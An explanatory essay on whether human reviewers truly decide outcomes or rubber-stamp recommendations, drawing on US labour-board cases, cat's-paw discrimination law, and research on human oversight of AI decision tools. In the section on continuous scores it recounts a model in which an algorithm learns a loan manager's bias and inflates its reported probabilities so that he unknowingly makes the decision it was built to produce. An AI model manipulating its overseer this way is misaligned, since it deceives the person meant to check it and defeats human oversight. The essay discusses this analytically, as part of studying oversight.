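# How to Tell Whether a Human or AI Reviewer Actually Decides the Outcome

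## What it means for a reviewer to decide an outcome

Many organisations settle individual cases in two steps. A recommender, either a person or a computer system, examines the case and proposes an outcome. A final decider then approves or rejects the proposal, and approval formally settles the case. Judges receive risk scores before they rule on pretrial release, loan managers receive credit scores before they lend, and personnel directors receive memos from supervisors before they dismiss employees. Both parties examine the case, so "reviewer" can mean either one.

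Some reviewers with formal authority over the final decision re-examine every case, while others sign whatever reaches them, and the signed decision looks the same either way. Under the law, this difference can determine whether a nurse may vote in a union election or which safeguards a rejected job applicant can claim.

In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) model a process in which an algorithm uses data to produce a recommendation and a human turns that recommendation into a decision. In this model, the algorithm can influence the outcome only through the person who reads its recommendation, so who decides depends on how that person responds to it.

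### A dismissal and a candidate score

Suppose a shift supervisor in a care home proposes dismissing an assistant for repeated lateness, and the personnel director signs the dismissal letter. The assistant receives the same letter whether the director checked the time sheets, heard the assistant's side and concluded that dismissal was right, or signed between two meetings because this supervisor is usually right.

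The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, gives an automated example in *Meaningful human involvement*. A recruitment tool rates each candidate red, amber or green based on written answers. The recruiting manager can see both the ratings and the answers, and is trained to review every score. But the manager concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has "rubber-stamped" the red rejections, which means approving the tool's recommendations without weighing them. The same manager may well be deciding the green cases, so a reviewer can decide some cases in a batch and not others.

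### Authority, agreement, investigation and effect

People who argue about such cases tend to confuse four things that can easily exist without one another: the formal authority to decide, agreement with the recommendation, independent investigation of the facts, and the causal effect of the recommendation on the outcome.

Formal authority is the right to settle the case, and an organisation chart usually shows who has it. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish it from real authority, which depends on who has the information. In their model, a well-informed superior picks the project she prefers, while a poorly informed one does best to rubber-stamp her subordinate's proposal, so rubber-stamping need not be laziness. They include overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and both are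 common wherever someone reviews cases in bulk. An article on the legal-news site Mondaq distinguishes a reviewer who can technically reject an output, but has several hundred items to clear by the end of the day, from one with the time and backing to disagree.

A reviewer with formal authority can also be subject to automation bias, as *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes. This bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Unlike someone who rubber-stamps, a reviewer with this bias may be trying to judge the case and still give the machine's answer too much weight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), drawing on earlier work, says that an effective overseer needs causal power over the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions. Formal authority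 can give a reviewer causal power, but not the other three.

Agreement is the easiest of the four to count and probably the most misleading. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right-hand side of the road. Every driver complies, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who diverts traffic does have power, because the drivers would otherwise have gone straight on. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue similarly in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that if reviewers approve most of an AI model's outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be ceremonial.

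Agreement can also hide influence in the opposite direction. Dahl described a "chameleon", a senator who guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it. His record matches the Senate's perfectly, but he has changed nobody's vote. Similarly, if a supervisor proposes only the dismissals she knows the director already wants, the director will approve all of them.

Independent investigation means that the final decider looks into the facts herself, beyond reading the recommendation. She can do this and still follow every recommendation. In *Children's Farm Home* (1997), the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that runs union elections, had to classify team leaders at a psychiatric service for adolescents. The team leaders wrote evaluations that bore on pay rises. The employer presented evidence that managers uniformly followed these evaluations, but the record also showed that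 managers made their own inquiries. In US labour law, to "effectively recommend" something generally means that superiors act on the recommendation without independent investigation, and the majority held that the team leaders did not effectively recommend pay rises. The dissenting member thought it was enough that managers uniformly followed the evaluations, and that a manager who thinks independently merely adds a view to the team leader's.

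Neither opinion addressed what would have happened if a team leader had recommended the opposite. A manager can investigate at length but look only for support for the proposal, while one who has worked beside the employee for years can reject a bad proposal without investigating at all. An investigation is good evidence that the final decision-maker had the means to depart from the recommendation, but it does not show how much the recommendation influenced her.

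### Measuring the effect

The causal effect of a recommendation is how much the chance of an outcome changes when only the recommendation changes. For a yes/no decision, let r be the recommender's original recommendation, R the recommendation that the final decider actually sees, and D the decision. The effect is

P(D=r | R=r) − P(D=r | R=not r)

Each term is the chance that the decision matches the original recommendation. The final decider sees that recommendation unaltered in the left-hand term and sees its opposite in the right-hand term.

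Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations and follow 960 of them. Someone then secretly reverses the recommendation in 100 further cases at each office, picked at random, and leaves the rest of each file unchanged. Office A follows 8 of the reversed recommendations, and Office B follows 96.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recommendations followed | 960 of 1,000 | 960 of 1,000 |
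| Reversed recommendations followed | 8 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| P(D=r \| R=r) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| P(D=r \| R=not r) | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Causal effect | 0.04 | 0.92 |

When the recommendation argues against the original outcome, the final decider in office A still reaches that outcome 92 times out of 100, compared with 4 times out of 100 in office B. Yet both offices have the same agreement rate and the same 4% override rate. With only 100 reversed recommendations, the estimated effect of office A's recommender has a margin of error of roughly 0.05 either way, so that recommender may have no effect, while the estimate for office B is far from zero.

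The formula closely resembles Dahl's. He measured A's power over B as the probability that B does something if A acts, minus the probability that B does it if A does not act. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99% chance if his professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power in that matter is 0.98. When Dahl ranked US senators, he compared a senator working for a bill with the same senator working against it. The office example similarly compares a recommendation with its opposite rather than with silence. The result therefore adds how much the recommendation raises the probability of the outcome, compared with saying nothing, to how much the opposite recommendation lowers it.

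*Rubber stamp errors*, a forum post, describes "reflexive contrarianism", in which a superior afraid of becoming a rubber stamp treats the proposal itself as evidence against the action. A final decider who did this consistently would have an effect below zero.

Reviewers who agree with an algorithm equally often can play very different roles in deciding the outcome. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models each judge as having a default decision, the one she would make without the algorithm, and a probability of complying when the algorithm's recommendation differs from that default. She matches the algorithm both when her default already agrees with it and when she complies, so her probability of complying is only a lower bound on how often the two match.

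If the probability of complying is the same in every case, it equals the causal effect, and the defaults can be calculated from the agreement rate. In office A, the final decider gives way in 4% of conflicts and would have chosen the recommended outcome about 96% of the time unaided. In office B, the final decider gives way in 92% of conflicts and would have chosen the recommended outcome half the time unaided.

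Cases where the reviewer already agreed with the AI are therefore weak evidence about reliance. When participants had recorded a decision before seeing the AI's advice, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measured reliance by counting how many of those who initially disagreed with the advice changed their minds. Ordinary workplaces seldom record that earlier decision. A single case also cannot show the effect of a recommendation. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) uses the term "potential decisions" for the decisions a person would make under each possible recommendation. Only one of these can be observed in any given case, so the effect has to be estimated by comparing groups of cases.

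### Influence that a reversal does not catch

The size of the effect does not always show whether the recommender has influence or whether the final decider has lost hers.

In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) raise a deeper version of this problem. They criticize the political theorist Brian Barry's distinction between luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness, the amount by which trying increases that probability. As they describe it, an actor whose wishes happen to coincide with those of powerful friends is lucky but not powerful. Office A's recommender would have 0.92 luck and 0.04 decisiveness, if we treat reversing the recommendation as equivalent to not trying. But Lukes and Haglund object that chance is an implausible explanation when outcomes systematically match someone's interests, and that one should ask what keeps them matching.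 For example, the firm that sold office A its scoring tool may also have written the manual from which the final decider learned her job. Reversing a few recommendations wouldn't change what she learned from the manual, so this test would count the firm's influence as coincidence.

The final decider's wishes can still matter when the effect is large. A director may sign her deputy's proposals unread because, over ten years, he has learned what she wants. She would sign reversed proposals too, so the effect would be close to 1. *Rubber stamp errors* observes that a proposal from one's agent is probably close to what one would have chosen after looking into the matter in depth. The director's preferences still shape the policy, but the deputy decides each case, which is what matters to an employee whose file he got wrong.

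When scores are on a continuous scale, a recommender can control a decision even if the decider never accepts its recommendation. Xu and Dean give the example of a loan manager who habitually discounts high probabilities of repayment. If he is shown the true figure of 0.80, he acts as though it were 0.67. An algorithm that has learned this habit reports 0.94, and he acts as though it were 0.80. His agreement rate is zero because he never adopts the reported number, but the algorithm still produces the decision it was built to produce. This works only while he is unaware of it. In their model, once the decider knows of the manipulation and responds strategically, the algorithm can do no more than recommend a range that contains the decision it was built to produce.

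### Who gains from which answer

In US labour law the issue is whether the recommender controls the outcome, while in the law on automated decisions it is whether the final decider does. The same facts bear on both issues: what the final decider looked at, how long she took, and whether she could and did reject the recommendation.

In labour law, however, the parties' interests are reversed. The Justice Department's brief in *NLRB v. Kentucky River Community Care, Inc.* quotes the statutory definition of a supervisor, which includes people with authority "effectively to recommend" actions such as discipline. The National Labor Relations Act's right to unionise does not cover supervisors, so an employer resisting a union benefits from proving that its senior staff's recommendations decide outcomes. In one NLRB case, the employer asserted that its nurses could effectively recommend discharge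 and promotion, and the union's side replied that the employer had not met its burden of proof.

A company that uses AI wants a finding that its managers decide, because it then avoids the rules on solely automated decisions. UK law defines these as decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, based on voluntary discussions with over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, concluded that many were probably making such decisions. Most had told the regulator that their tools only supported decisions, since hiring managers reviewed the scores and picked the candidates. Uber made the same argument when drivers challenged their dismissals in the Netherlands, citing the staff who were supposed to have checked the algorithm's decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that those checks were not much more than "a purely symbolic act" (Fountain Court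 Chambers, 2023).

A care company might argue in one hearing that its directors sign whatever the nurses propose, and in another hearing that year that its recruiters think hard about whatever the software proposes. Both claims could be true, since people may trust a colleague and distrust a score. But the company could cite a log showing 96% agreement as evidence for either claim, because reviewers could agree that often by deferring or by considering each case carefully and reaching the same conclusion.

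## How labour boards decide whether a recommendation is effective

US labour officials have argued for decades about whose judgment settles a personnel decision, because the answer determines who may join a union. Section 2(11) of the National Labor Relations Act defines a supervisor as anyone with authority to take at least one of twelve kinds of action towards other employees, including hiring, promoting, disciplining and discharging them, or "effectively to recommend" such action. The person must also act in the employer's interest and use independent judgment, so routine or clerical work doesn't count. Chairman Gould, dissenting in the NLRB's *Union Square Theatre Management, Inc* (1998), noted that when Congress denied supervisors the right to unionise, it had in mind the conflict of interest of union members who are aligned with management.

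The word "effectively" largely determines which recommendations make an employee a supervisor. If every proposal counted, any experienced employee who spoke up about a colleague would be a supervisor, but a test that counted only signatures would exclude many people who run their departments.

The issue often reaches the National Labor Relations Board (the Board) when a regional director, the official who hears election cases first, has to decide who may vote. An employer can also raise it after losing an election, or when defending a firing by arguing that the Act never protected the person fired.

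The party claiming that someone is a supervisor, usually the employer, must prove that the claim is more likely true than not. When the employer loses, the Board has often found only that the evidence was insufficient. A ruling that a nurse's recommendations are not effective is therefore poor evidence that her manager decides independently.

### Following a recommendation is not enough

The NLRB still cites the test from *Children's Farm Home*, a case about team leaders at a psychiatric service. A recommendation counts as effective only if superiors generally act on it without investigating independently. It is not enough "that the recommendation is ultimately followed". The Board traced the principle to a 1970 decision about a telephone company.

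The test helps to separate deference from independent agreement. A manager who knows only what the recommender told her about the case can hardly have reached the same answer on her own. If managers usually agree with recommendations and don't investigate the cases themselves, this suggests that the recommendations have a large causal effect on their decisions, although neither fact is enough alone. The inference is weaker when the manager already knows the employee well.

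Several incidents in the record show why the majority wanted more than a match between recommendation and result. One team leader recommended a larger than normal raise for an employee. The employee also went to the team leader's superior, who considered his education and his skills with clients, decided he deserved a significant raise, and granted it. The superior might have done so without the recommendation, though a tally would include it among those followed. Another team leader recommended an on-call worker for a full-time post and the worker got it, but the record did not establish whether the recommendation was the reason. A third thought an employee was unfit to work and suggested some days off. The superior made a minimal independent investigation, telephoning the employee at home, before granting three days' paid leave.

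The record also contained a recommendation that failed. A team leader objected to a job applicant, and the employer hired the applicant anyway.

In his dissent, Member Higgins relied on testimony that managers uniformly agreed with team leaders' recommendations. The regional director had dismissed that testimony as conclusory. Higgins replied that whether managers follow recommendations is a question of fact, which a witness had answered without rebuttal. This is a fair point about the agreement rate, but the regional director had also found no evidence that any employee gained or lost a raise on a team leader's word without further investigation, and uniform agreement does not provide that evidence.

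The word "generally" in the Board's test allowed exceptions. The Board left the word out when it quoted the test in *OQ Chemicals Corporation*, an order of April 2026. The omission did not affect the order, but someone who read only that quotation would think the rule was stricter than it was in 1997.

### DirecTV and the forms that management rarely rejected

The satellite television company DirecTV lost a case in which its managers had almost always agreed with the recommender. According to the NLRB's *DIRECTV U.S. DIRECTV Holdings LLC* (2011), employees voted 85 to 80 for a union in April 2010. Field supervisors, the first level above the hourly workers, had apparently taken part in pro-union activity. If they legally counted as supervisors, the company might have been entitled to a new election.

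According to the law firm Vorys's account of the decision, field supervisors monitored employees' productivity, examined their work and inspected their vehicles. They could give verbal warnings, but for anything more serious they filled in an "employee consultation form" recommending action to higher management. Several levels of management and a human resources manager reviewed each form before accepting or rejecting it, and the company established that higher management rarely rejected one.

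The Board ruled 2–1 against DirecTV. As Vorys reports, the majority thought the company had proved only that management ultimately followed the recommendations, not how much weight managers gave them. The majority also treated the review by other levels of management as independent investigation, and said DirecTV had failed to show how the forms affected an employee's job status or later discipline.

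Member Hayes dissented. He saw the later review as a precaution any employer would take to comply with federal and state employment law, and he noted that managers had approved forms seeking discipline up to termination and carried out that discipline.

The disagreement is about what the managers were reviewing. Suppose a field supervisor reports on a form that a technician left a job unfinished. A human resources manager might check that the form cites the right rule and that the technician received the required earlier warning. She could do this carefully without learning whether the technician finished the job. If all the reviewers did only this, the company accepted the field supervisor's account of the facts unchecked, however many people signed the form. If one of them rang the customer, the low rejection rate might mean only that field supervisors usually got the facts right. The company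 had the burden of showing which of these happened, and it could not do so with a count of rejections.

In its May 2026 order in *Refugee and Immigrant Care Center for Education and Legal Services*, the Board declined to rely on a regional director's suggestion that a human resources department independently investigates applicants merely by screening them beforehand or checking references after the hiring decision. The employer still lost on hiring because it had not shown that the unit directors followed the recommendations without investigating the applicants themselves.

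### A manager who took the recommender's word

An employer won on the same test in the NLRB's *Starwood Hotels & Resorts Worldwide, Inc., d/b/a Sheraton Universal Hotel* (2007). The hotel had fired Kevin Grace, a front desk supervisor, for refusing to remove a union button. An administrative law judge found the dismissal unlawful, and the hotel appealed to the Board, arguing that Grace was a supervisor whom the Act did not protect.

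The evidence centred on one incident, in which a desk agent argued with a guest and then punched a wall. Grace spoke to the guest and to two other agents who had seen it, and described the incident in an email to his superiors. The next day he met Tony Fernandez, the director of rooms, and recommended the most severe discipline possible. Fernandez and another manager issued a written warning, skipping the verbal warning that normally came first. Fernandez testified that he accepted Grace's account because Grace was his supervisor at the front office and "what he says goes".

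The judge had suspected that the managers made their own inquiries, because the warning notice seemed to contain details missing from Grace's email. The Board compared the two documents. According to the notice, the guest had found the agent aggressive, rude and alarming; according to the email, the guest had called him confrontational, accusatory and rude. The Board concluded that the notice merely paraphrased the email. Anyone with both documents can repeat this comparison. A fact that appears only in the final decision suggests another source, but the absence of new facts is weaker evidence that nobody investigated, because a manager could have asked around and heard the same story.

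The dissenting member thought the case was too close for the hotel to have met its burden, because the hotel's lawyers never asked Fernandez whether he or anyone else had investigated. The majority considered "what he says goes" a sufficient answer.

The skipped step is better evidence of Grace's influence than the agreement is. Managers departed from the hotel's usual sequence after he asked them to be severe, which suggests that his request affected the outcome. But punching a wall is serious, and Fernandez might have skipped the step no matter who reported it.

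Fernandez testified that Grace's recommendation against a job applicant "would have been fatal", while Fernandez would still have interviewed an applicant Grace favoured. Grace could apparently block a hire more reliably than he could secure one. The hotel offered no example of a rejection, but the NLRB held that it didn't need one, because Section 2(11) requires only that a person have the authority, though the evidence must show that the authority exists.

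### The Sixth Circuit asks whether managers "give weight"

An employer that loses before the Board can refuse to bargain with the union, and the dispute then moves to a federal appeals court. The court asks whether the Board's finding is supported by substantial evidence, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. The Sixth Circuit's *NLRB v. Lakepointe Senior Care* (2017) concerned "charge nurses" at a long-term care home in Michigan who wrote up nursing assistants for misconduct. In 2005 the Board found that the home's charge nurses were supervisors. About ten years later the Board's regional director found that they were not, the nurses voted for a union, and the home refused to bargain.

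The Sixth Circuit sided with the home. It first defined an effective recommendation as one that managers "give weight" to, and later in the opinion as one that they give substantial weight to or regularly rely on. Read literally, the first definition sets a low bar, because a manager can give weight to a nurse's view, then investigate for a week and decide for herself. It could cover a recommendation that has any effect at all on the decision, whereas the Board's test is whether managers act on the recommendation without checking it.

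The home's evidence went well beyond what the looser wording required. A nurse who learned of a violation could counsel the assistant, do nothing, or fill in a disciplinary form. The assistant would not face discipline without a form. The director of nursing and the human resources manager testified that discipline had followed every form they could remember, and that they routinely approved forms without questioning the allegations. Unlike a simple agreement rate, this testimony covers what happened both when the nurse recommended discipline and when she did not. The nurse seems to have decided whether an assistant was disciplined, though managers chose the level of discipline.

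The documents provided much less evidence than the testimony. The home submitted four forms, all of which had led to discipline. If managers acted on only 47% of forms, a random draw of four would still have a 5% chance of containing only forms that led to discipline, and a party to a lawsuit does not choose its exhibits at random. The argument therefore depended mostly on the managers' memory, which no witness contradicted.

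The Sixth Circuit also took a narrow view of what counts as independent investigation. The Board pointed to three cases in which managers had made inquiries before retyping the nurse's handwritten form. In one, a manager went back to the nurse and accepted her statements at face value. In another, the human resources manager asked for supporting documents in case someone later questioned the nurse's decision. In the third, an assistant was reported for neglecting a resident. Managers discussed how serious this was, spoke to the nurse, and found that the assistant had also falsified her care records, but they never investigated whether the neglect had occurred. The court held that none of these was an independent investigation, and that an occasional one would not matter if other evidence showed that the recommendations were effective.

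The neglect case is the hardest to accept, because the managers uncovered falsified records that were not mentioned on the nurse's form and could have affected the penalty. But the court's distinction is useful to anyone reading a file. Talking to the recommender again, collecting papers to defend the outcome and debating the penalty all leave the recommender's account of the facts untested. None of the three files showed that a manager had spoken to the accused assistant or to another witness when deciding whether to discipline her.

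In discrimination cases, employers have a reason to want the opposite finding, because they argue in their defence that the final decider investigated independently.

### University faculty

The same problem arises on a larger scale at universities, where professors vote on proposals that deans, provosts and trustees have formal authority to reject. Faculty cases also involve a different legal category, "managerial employees", meaning people who make or carry out their employer's policies. Courts exclude them from the Act's protection, although the statute does not mention them. The question is therefore whether faculty control policy, and their recommendations count as control if they are effective.

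In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the university's full-time faculty were managerial. They determined the curriculum, grading policies and admission standards in practice, though not always formally. Administrators could veto faculty decisions, but the majority thought this rarely used veto did not diminish the faculty's effective power. The majority thus treated a low override rate as evidence that the recommenders were in control, an inference the Board refused to draw in *Children's Farm Home*.

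In dissent, Justice Brennan explained the same record differently. He argued that the administration kept the final say and gave the faculty's views whatever weight it thought they deserved in light of the institution's needs. On his account, administrators followed professors' recommendations because of their expertise and could stop doing so. The majority answered that at a university like Yeshiva the faculty's professional interests could not be separated from the institution's. The record contained so few proposals administrators disliked that neither Brennan nor the majority could tell what administrators would have done with one.

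The Board tried to make the standard more exact in *Pacific Lutheran University* (2014). It listed five areas of university decision-making and gave academic programmes, enrolment and finances more weight than academic policy and personnel matters. Within each area, the party claiming that faculty are managerial must prove that the faculty exercise actual control or make effective recommendations. For recommendations to count as effective, administrators must "almost always" follow them. The Board treated recommendations as effective if they routinely take effect without independent review by the administration.

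The Board also required actual authority rather than authority on paper. A faculty handbook that gives a committee responsibility for the curriculum doesn't prove that the committee controls it. The university has to provide specific evidence of how many recommendations the committee made, what kind they were, and what administrators did with them before they took effect.

Member Johnson, dissenting, called this standard nearly impossible to meet. He has a point, because new degree programmes cost money and a responsible provost looks into them before approving them. If that counts as independent review, a faculty could have all its proposals adopted and still fail to meet the standard. But the Board has good reason to demand detail, because a faculty senate might propose only what it knows the provost will accept.

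*Elon University* (2021) changed a different part of the framework and left the requirements for an effective recommendation as they were. After *Pacific Lutheran*, the Board had asked whether the group seeking a union, often teachers without tenure, held a majority on the committees that controlled policy. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that majority test in 2019, reasoning that a minority can still belong to a body that manages the university. The Board accepted the criticism in *Elon* and now asks whether a faculty body exercises effective control, and then whether the university's structure and practice include the group in that body. The Board found under this test that Elon's visiting, limited-term and adjunct teachers were not managerial, so they kept their right to unionise.

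### Which evidence persuades the Board

The Board's 2026 orders show how it now weighs particular kinds of proof. Most are short orders in which the Board declines to review a regional director's decision and gives its reasoning in a footnote, so they show which evidence was enough more often than they explain why it was enough.

A count of accepted recommendations can persuade the Board when the employer also shows what the superior did before accepting them. In the NLRB's *Counterpulse* (July 2026), the employer wanted its producing technical director classed as a supervisor. He interviewed candidates on his own, assessed their technical abilities and recommended whom to hire. The executive director had approved every recommendation without reviewing documentation or making further inquiries, and the employer won. The Board quoted an earlier decision under which recommendations are effective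 if superiors "routinely or usually" follow them without independent investigation. For faculty, it requires a higher frequency, "almost always". The order does not give the number of recommendations, which matters because approval of all of three hires would be much weaker evidence than approval of all of thirty.

An employer can win a case with a superior's testimony that she trusts the recommender, as the Sheraton did, but its own documents can undermine that testimony. In *OQ Chemicals*, a maintenance supervisor testified that work group leads usually identified candidates for "Step-Up" positions and that he did not second-guess them. Company policy, however, required an extensive evaluation and training checklist with approval from an area trainer, an area team leader and the operations manager. The NLRB held that without more detailed evidence of how this process worked, the employer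 had not proved that the leads effectively recommended promotions. The policy did not prove that the three approvers checked anything, and they may well have signed whatever reached them. But the employer had the burden of proof, so the uncertainty counted against it.

General testimony is weak evidence that a recommendation is effective. *Overseas Shipholding Group, Inc*, an order of March 2026, concerned how ships' chief mates assigned work, not recommendations, but it raised the same problem of proof. The employer's witnesses said that chief mates considered junior officers' abilities when giving them tasks. The Board called this evidence "generalized and self-serving" and noted that it lacked concrete instances. By contrast, the record in *Union Square Theatre* named the technical directors, the jobs and the workers they had hired, including some 50 people one director hired to renovate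 a theatre. The Board had earlier refused to review a finding that the directors were ordinary employees, but it reversed itself. Those directors hired people directly. The managing director sometimes approved the decision to hire but did not review the choice of individuals.

Job titles and descriptions help mainly as background. DirecTV's employees had "supervisor" in their title but did not lose their legal protections as employees because of it. Lakepointe's nurses signed their forms above a line marked "supervisor", but the court relied far more on what managers did with the forms afterwards.

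An employer can prove that a recommendation controls the outcome and still lose, because the recommender must also have used independent judgment. A clerk who passes on every applicant with a valid licence, for example, might determine who gets hired without exercising judgment in the legal sense. The NLRB decided *Start Small. Think Big., Inc* (2026) on this requirement, in a two-to-one order issued in July. The majority assumed that a finance programme manager, Ian McDermott, could effectively recommend hiring, but found almost nothing in the record about how he chose, apart from his statement that he had favoured one candidate because he thought she would stay for the long term. Member Mayer dissented, citing testimony from McDermott's superior that he would not have gone ahead with that candidate without McDermott's recommendation. That testimony directly addresses whether the recommendation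 affected the outcome, but the majority's objection was about the quality of McDermott's own thinking.

Cases in which the superior leaned the other way are more informative than any of this, but they rarely appear in the record. An NLRB regional director's April 2026 decision, *Foss Maritime Company, LLC*, contains two. A manager at the tugboat company testified that he takes captains at their word when they recommend someone and the company has room to hire. He had once hired a captain on another captain's recommendation although he was not keen on the candidate at interview, and he had hired a second mate he considered middling. Captains' advice also led the company to offer some applicants a lower post than the one they had interviewed for.

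In those two hires, the manager who made the final decision had independent information from interviewing the candidate and had doubts, but he still followed the captain's recommendation. The regional director found that the company's captains and chief mates were supervisors and dismissed the union's petition, on a record that also covered their authority on board and the effect of their evaluations on bonuses and promotions. The evidence of the manager's doubts came from the manager himself, at a hearing where his employer stood to gain from it. The union called no witnesses, and neither side called a captain.

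## How courts trace a decision back to whoever recommended it

An employer accused of discrimination, unlike one resisting a union, usually benefits from showing that its managers do not simply sign what a supervisor proposes. If a prejudiced supervisor reported an employee but an unprejudiced manager investigated and ordered the dismissal, the employer can argue that prejudice played no part in the dismissal.

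American lawyers call this a "cat's paw" case, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire. The cat burns its paws, and the monkey takes the chestnuts. In the workplace version, the manager who signs the dismissal may have no ill will toward the employee.

### A hostile supervisor and a neutral manager

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and Army reservist whose training took him away one weekend a month and two to three weeks a year. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, asked a colleague to help her "get rid of him". Her boss, Michael Korenchuk, knew she was out to get Staub.

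In January 2004 Mulally gave Staub a written warning for leaving his work area. Staub said the rule she cited did not exist and that he had not broken it anyway. The warning ordered him to report to Mulally or Korenchuk whenever he had no patients. In April, Korenchuk told Linda Buck, the vice president of human resources, that Staub had left his desk without informing a supervisor. Staub said he had left Korenchuk a voicemail. Buck relied on Korenchuk's accusation, read Staub's personnel file and fired him. Staub then filed a grievance claiming that Mulally had invented the allegation behind the warning. Buck discussed the claim with another personnel officer but not with Mulally, and stood by the firing.

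Staub claimed that Mulally and Korenchuk were hostile to reservists and had influenced Buck, but not that Buck was hostile herself. A jury awarded him $57,640. The Seventh Circuit appeals court overturned the verdict because its precedents required the recommender to have had "singular influence" over a decision made in "blind reliance" on the recommender. Buck had also heard a complaint from one of Staub's co-workers and had read his file. The court admitted that her investigation could have been more thorough, but thought it was enough that she had not relied wholly on one source.

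That rule comes close to requiring the recommender to be the sole cause of the decision. One problem is that the final decider's sources may not be independent of each other. When Buck looked beyond Korenchuk's accusation, she found a warning in Staub's file written by Mulally, the other person Staub accused of bias.

All eight participating justices agreed that the appeals court was wrong. Under the majority's rule, an employer is liable if a supervisor's act is motivated by hostility to military service, is intended to cause a dismissal or similar action, and is a "proximate cause" of that result. Proximate cause requires some direct relation between the conduct and the harm, which excludes remote or purely accidental links. A dismissal can have several proximate causes, so Buck's judgment could be one and Korenchuk's accusation another.

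The hospital argued that an employer should at least be protected when the final decider has investigated the claim of bias herself and rejected it. The majority refused to make that a fixed rule. An employer escapes liability if the investigation leads to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased act, and under the military-service statute the employer has to prove this. If Buck had discovered that Staub was stealing supplies and fired him for theft, Korenchuk's accusation would have prompted her inquiry but not supplied the reason for the dismissal. If she had merely asked Korenchuk to repeat his story and believed him, the accusation would have remained a cause, however long she spent on the case.

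Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed with the result but wanted to give investigations more weight. In his view, an employer delegates the decision to the recommender if its officer merely rubber-stamps the recommendation, and delegates part of it if the officer has been warned of bias and does not investigate. But an officer who investigates reasonably and finds too little to dispute the report makes the decision herself, as a judge does when she believes a witness.

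The majority replied that a witness, unlike a supervisor, does not act for the employer. It added that an investigator who relies on the biased supervisor for her facts has delegated the fact-finding to him. Alito is right that nearly every decision-maker depends on someone else's account of the facts. But a judge normally hears the other side question the witness, while Buck did not even ask Mulally about Staub's allegation.

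The documents and the timing supported Staub. In the termination notice, Buck said that Staub had ignored the directive in Mulally's warning, and there was evidence that she fired him immediately after Korenchuk reported him. A dismissal letter that gives only the recommender's reason is good evidence that the recommender influenced the decision, though a manager with several reasons may write down only the one that is easiest to defend.

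Losing a cat's paw case does not show that the final decider acted independently. Staub also had to show that his supervisors were hostile and meant to get him fired. A well-meaning supervisor who misreads a time sheet can determine a dismissal just as completely, but *Staub* gives the employee no claim. The majority did not decide whether an employer is liable for a biased co-worker's report. The ruling directly covers only discrimination against people in military service, but SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap* (2011) noted that the statute's wording closely resembles that of other anti-discrimination laws.

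### Delegating by relying on advice

Two years later, in *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), the Supreme Court had to define "supervisor" for harassment claims under Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Maetta Vance, a catering assistant, alleged racial harassment by Saundra Davis, a catering specialist. An employer is strictly liable when a supervisor's harassment culminates in a dismissal, a demotion or another "tangible employment action", but when the harasser is a co-worker, the employer is liable only if the employer was negligent.

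Both sides agreed that Davis could not hire, fire, demote, promote, transfer or discipline Vance. The Court ruled five to four that a "supervisor" is only someone the employer has empowered to take tangible employment actions against the victim, and Vance lost.

An employer could try to evade a rule based on formal power by giving all the power to one official in a distant office. The majority in *Vance* answered that such an official would probably have to rely on people who actually work with the employee. In that case, it said, the employer "may be held to have effectively delegated the power" to those whose recommendations it relies on. This passage did not affect the outcome, and the Court did not say how much reliance amounts to delegation.

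The opinion describes two earlier cases. In one, the harasser's promotion of his victim needed approval from his own superior, who merely signed the paperwork. In the other, the harasser ran a city's lifeguards, and his hiring decisions needed approval from higher management. According to the victim's brief in that case, nobody had been hired in twenty years without his recommendation. As with the front desk supervisor at the Sheraton, this is better evidence that he could block a hire than that he could secure one, because it doesn't cover people he recommended but the city turned down.

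Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, preferred the guidance of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. Under that guidance, a supervisor was anyone with authority to "recommend tangible employment decisions" or to direct an employee's daily work. The majority thought this too vague for judges and juries to apply. It also declined to use labour law's definition of a supervisor, which serves a different purpose. A nurse whose recommendations make her a supervisor in a union election may therefore be a co-worker in a harassment suit, unless the court finds that her employer delegated its power to her.

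### Recommendations with "particular weight"

In disputes over overtime pay, the employer again wants the employee's recommendations to count. Federal law exempts executives from its overtime rules, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets four conditions. The employee must earn a salary above a set level, have management as her primary duty, and regularly direct at least two other employees. She must either have authority to hire or fire, or make recommendations on hiring, firing, promotion and similar changes that receive "particular weight".

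The Code of Federal Regulations' *Particular weight* section, 29 CFR 541.105, lists three factors:

- whether making such recommendations is part of the employee's job
- how often she makes them or superiors request them
- how often superiors rely on them

The list is not exhaustive. The recommendations must generally concern people she regularly directs, so an occasional remark about a co-worker doesn't qualify. *29 CFR 541.105* also provides that a recommendation can have particular weight even if a higher manager's recommendation matters more and somebody else makes the final decision.

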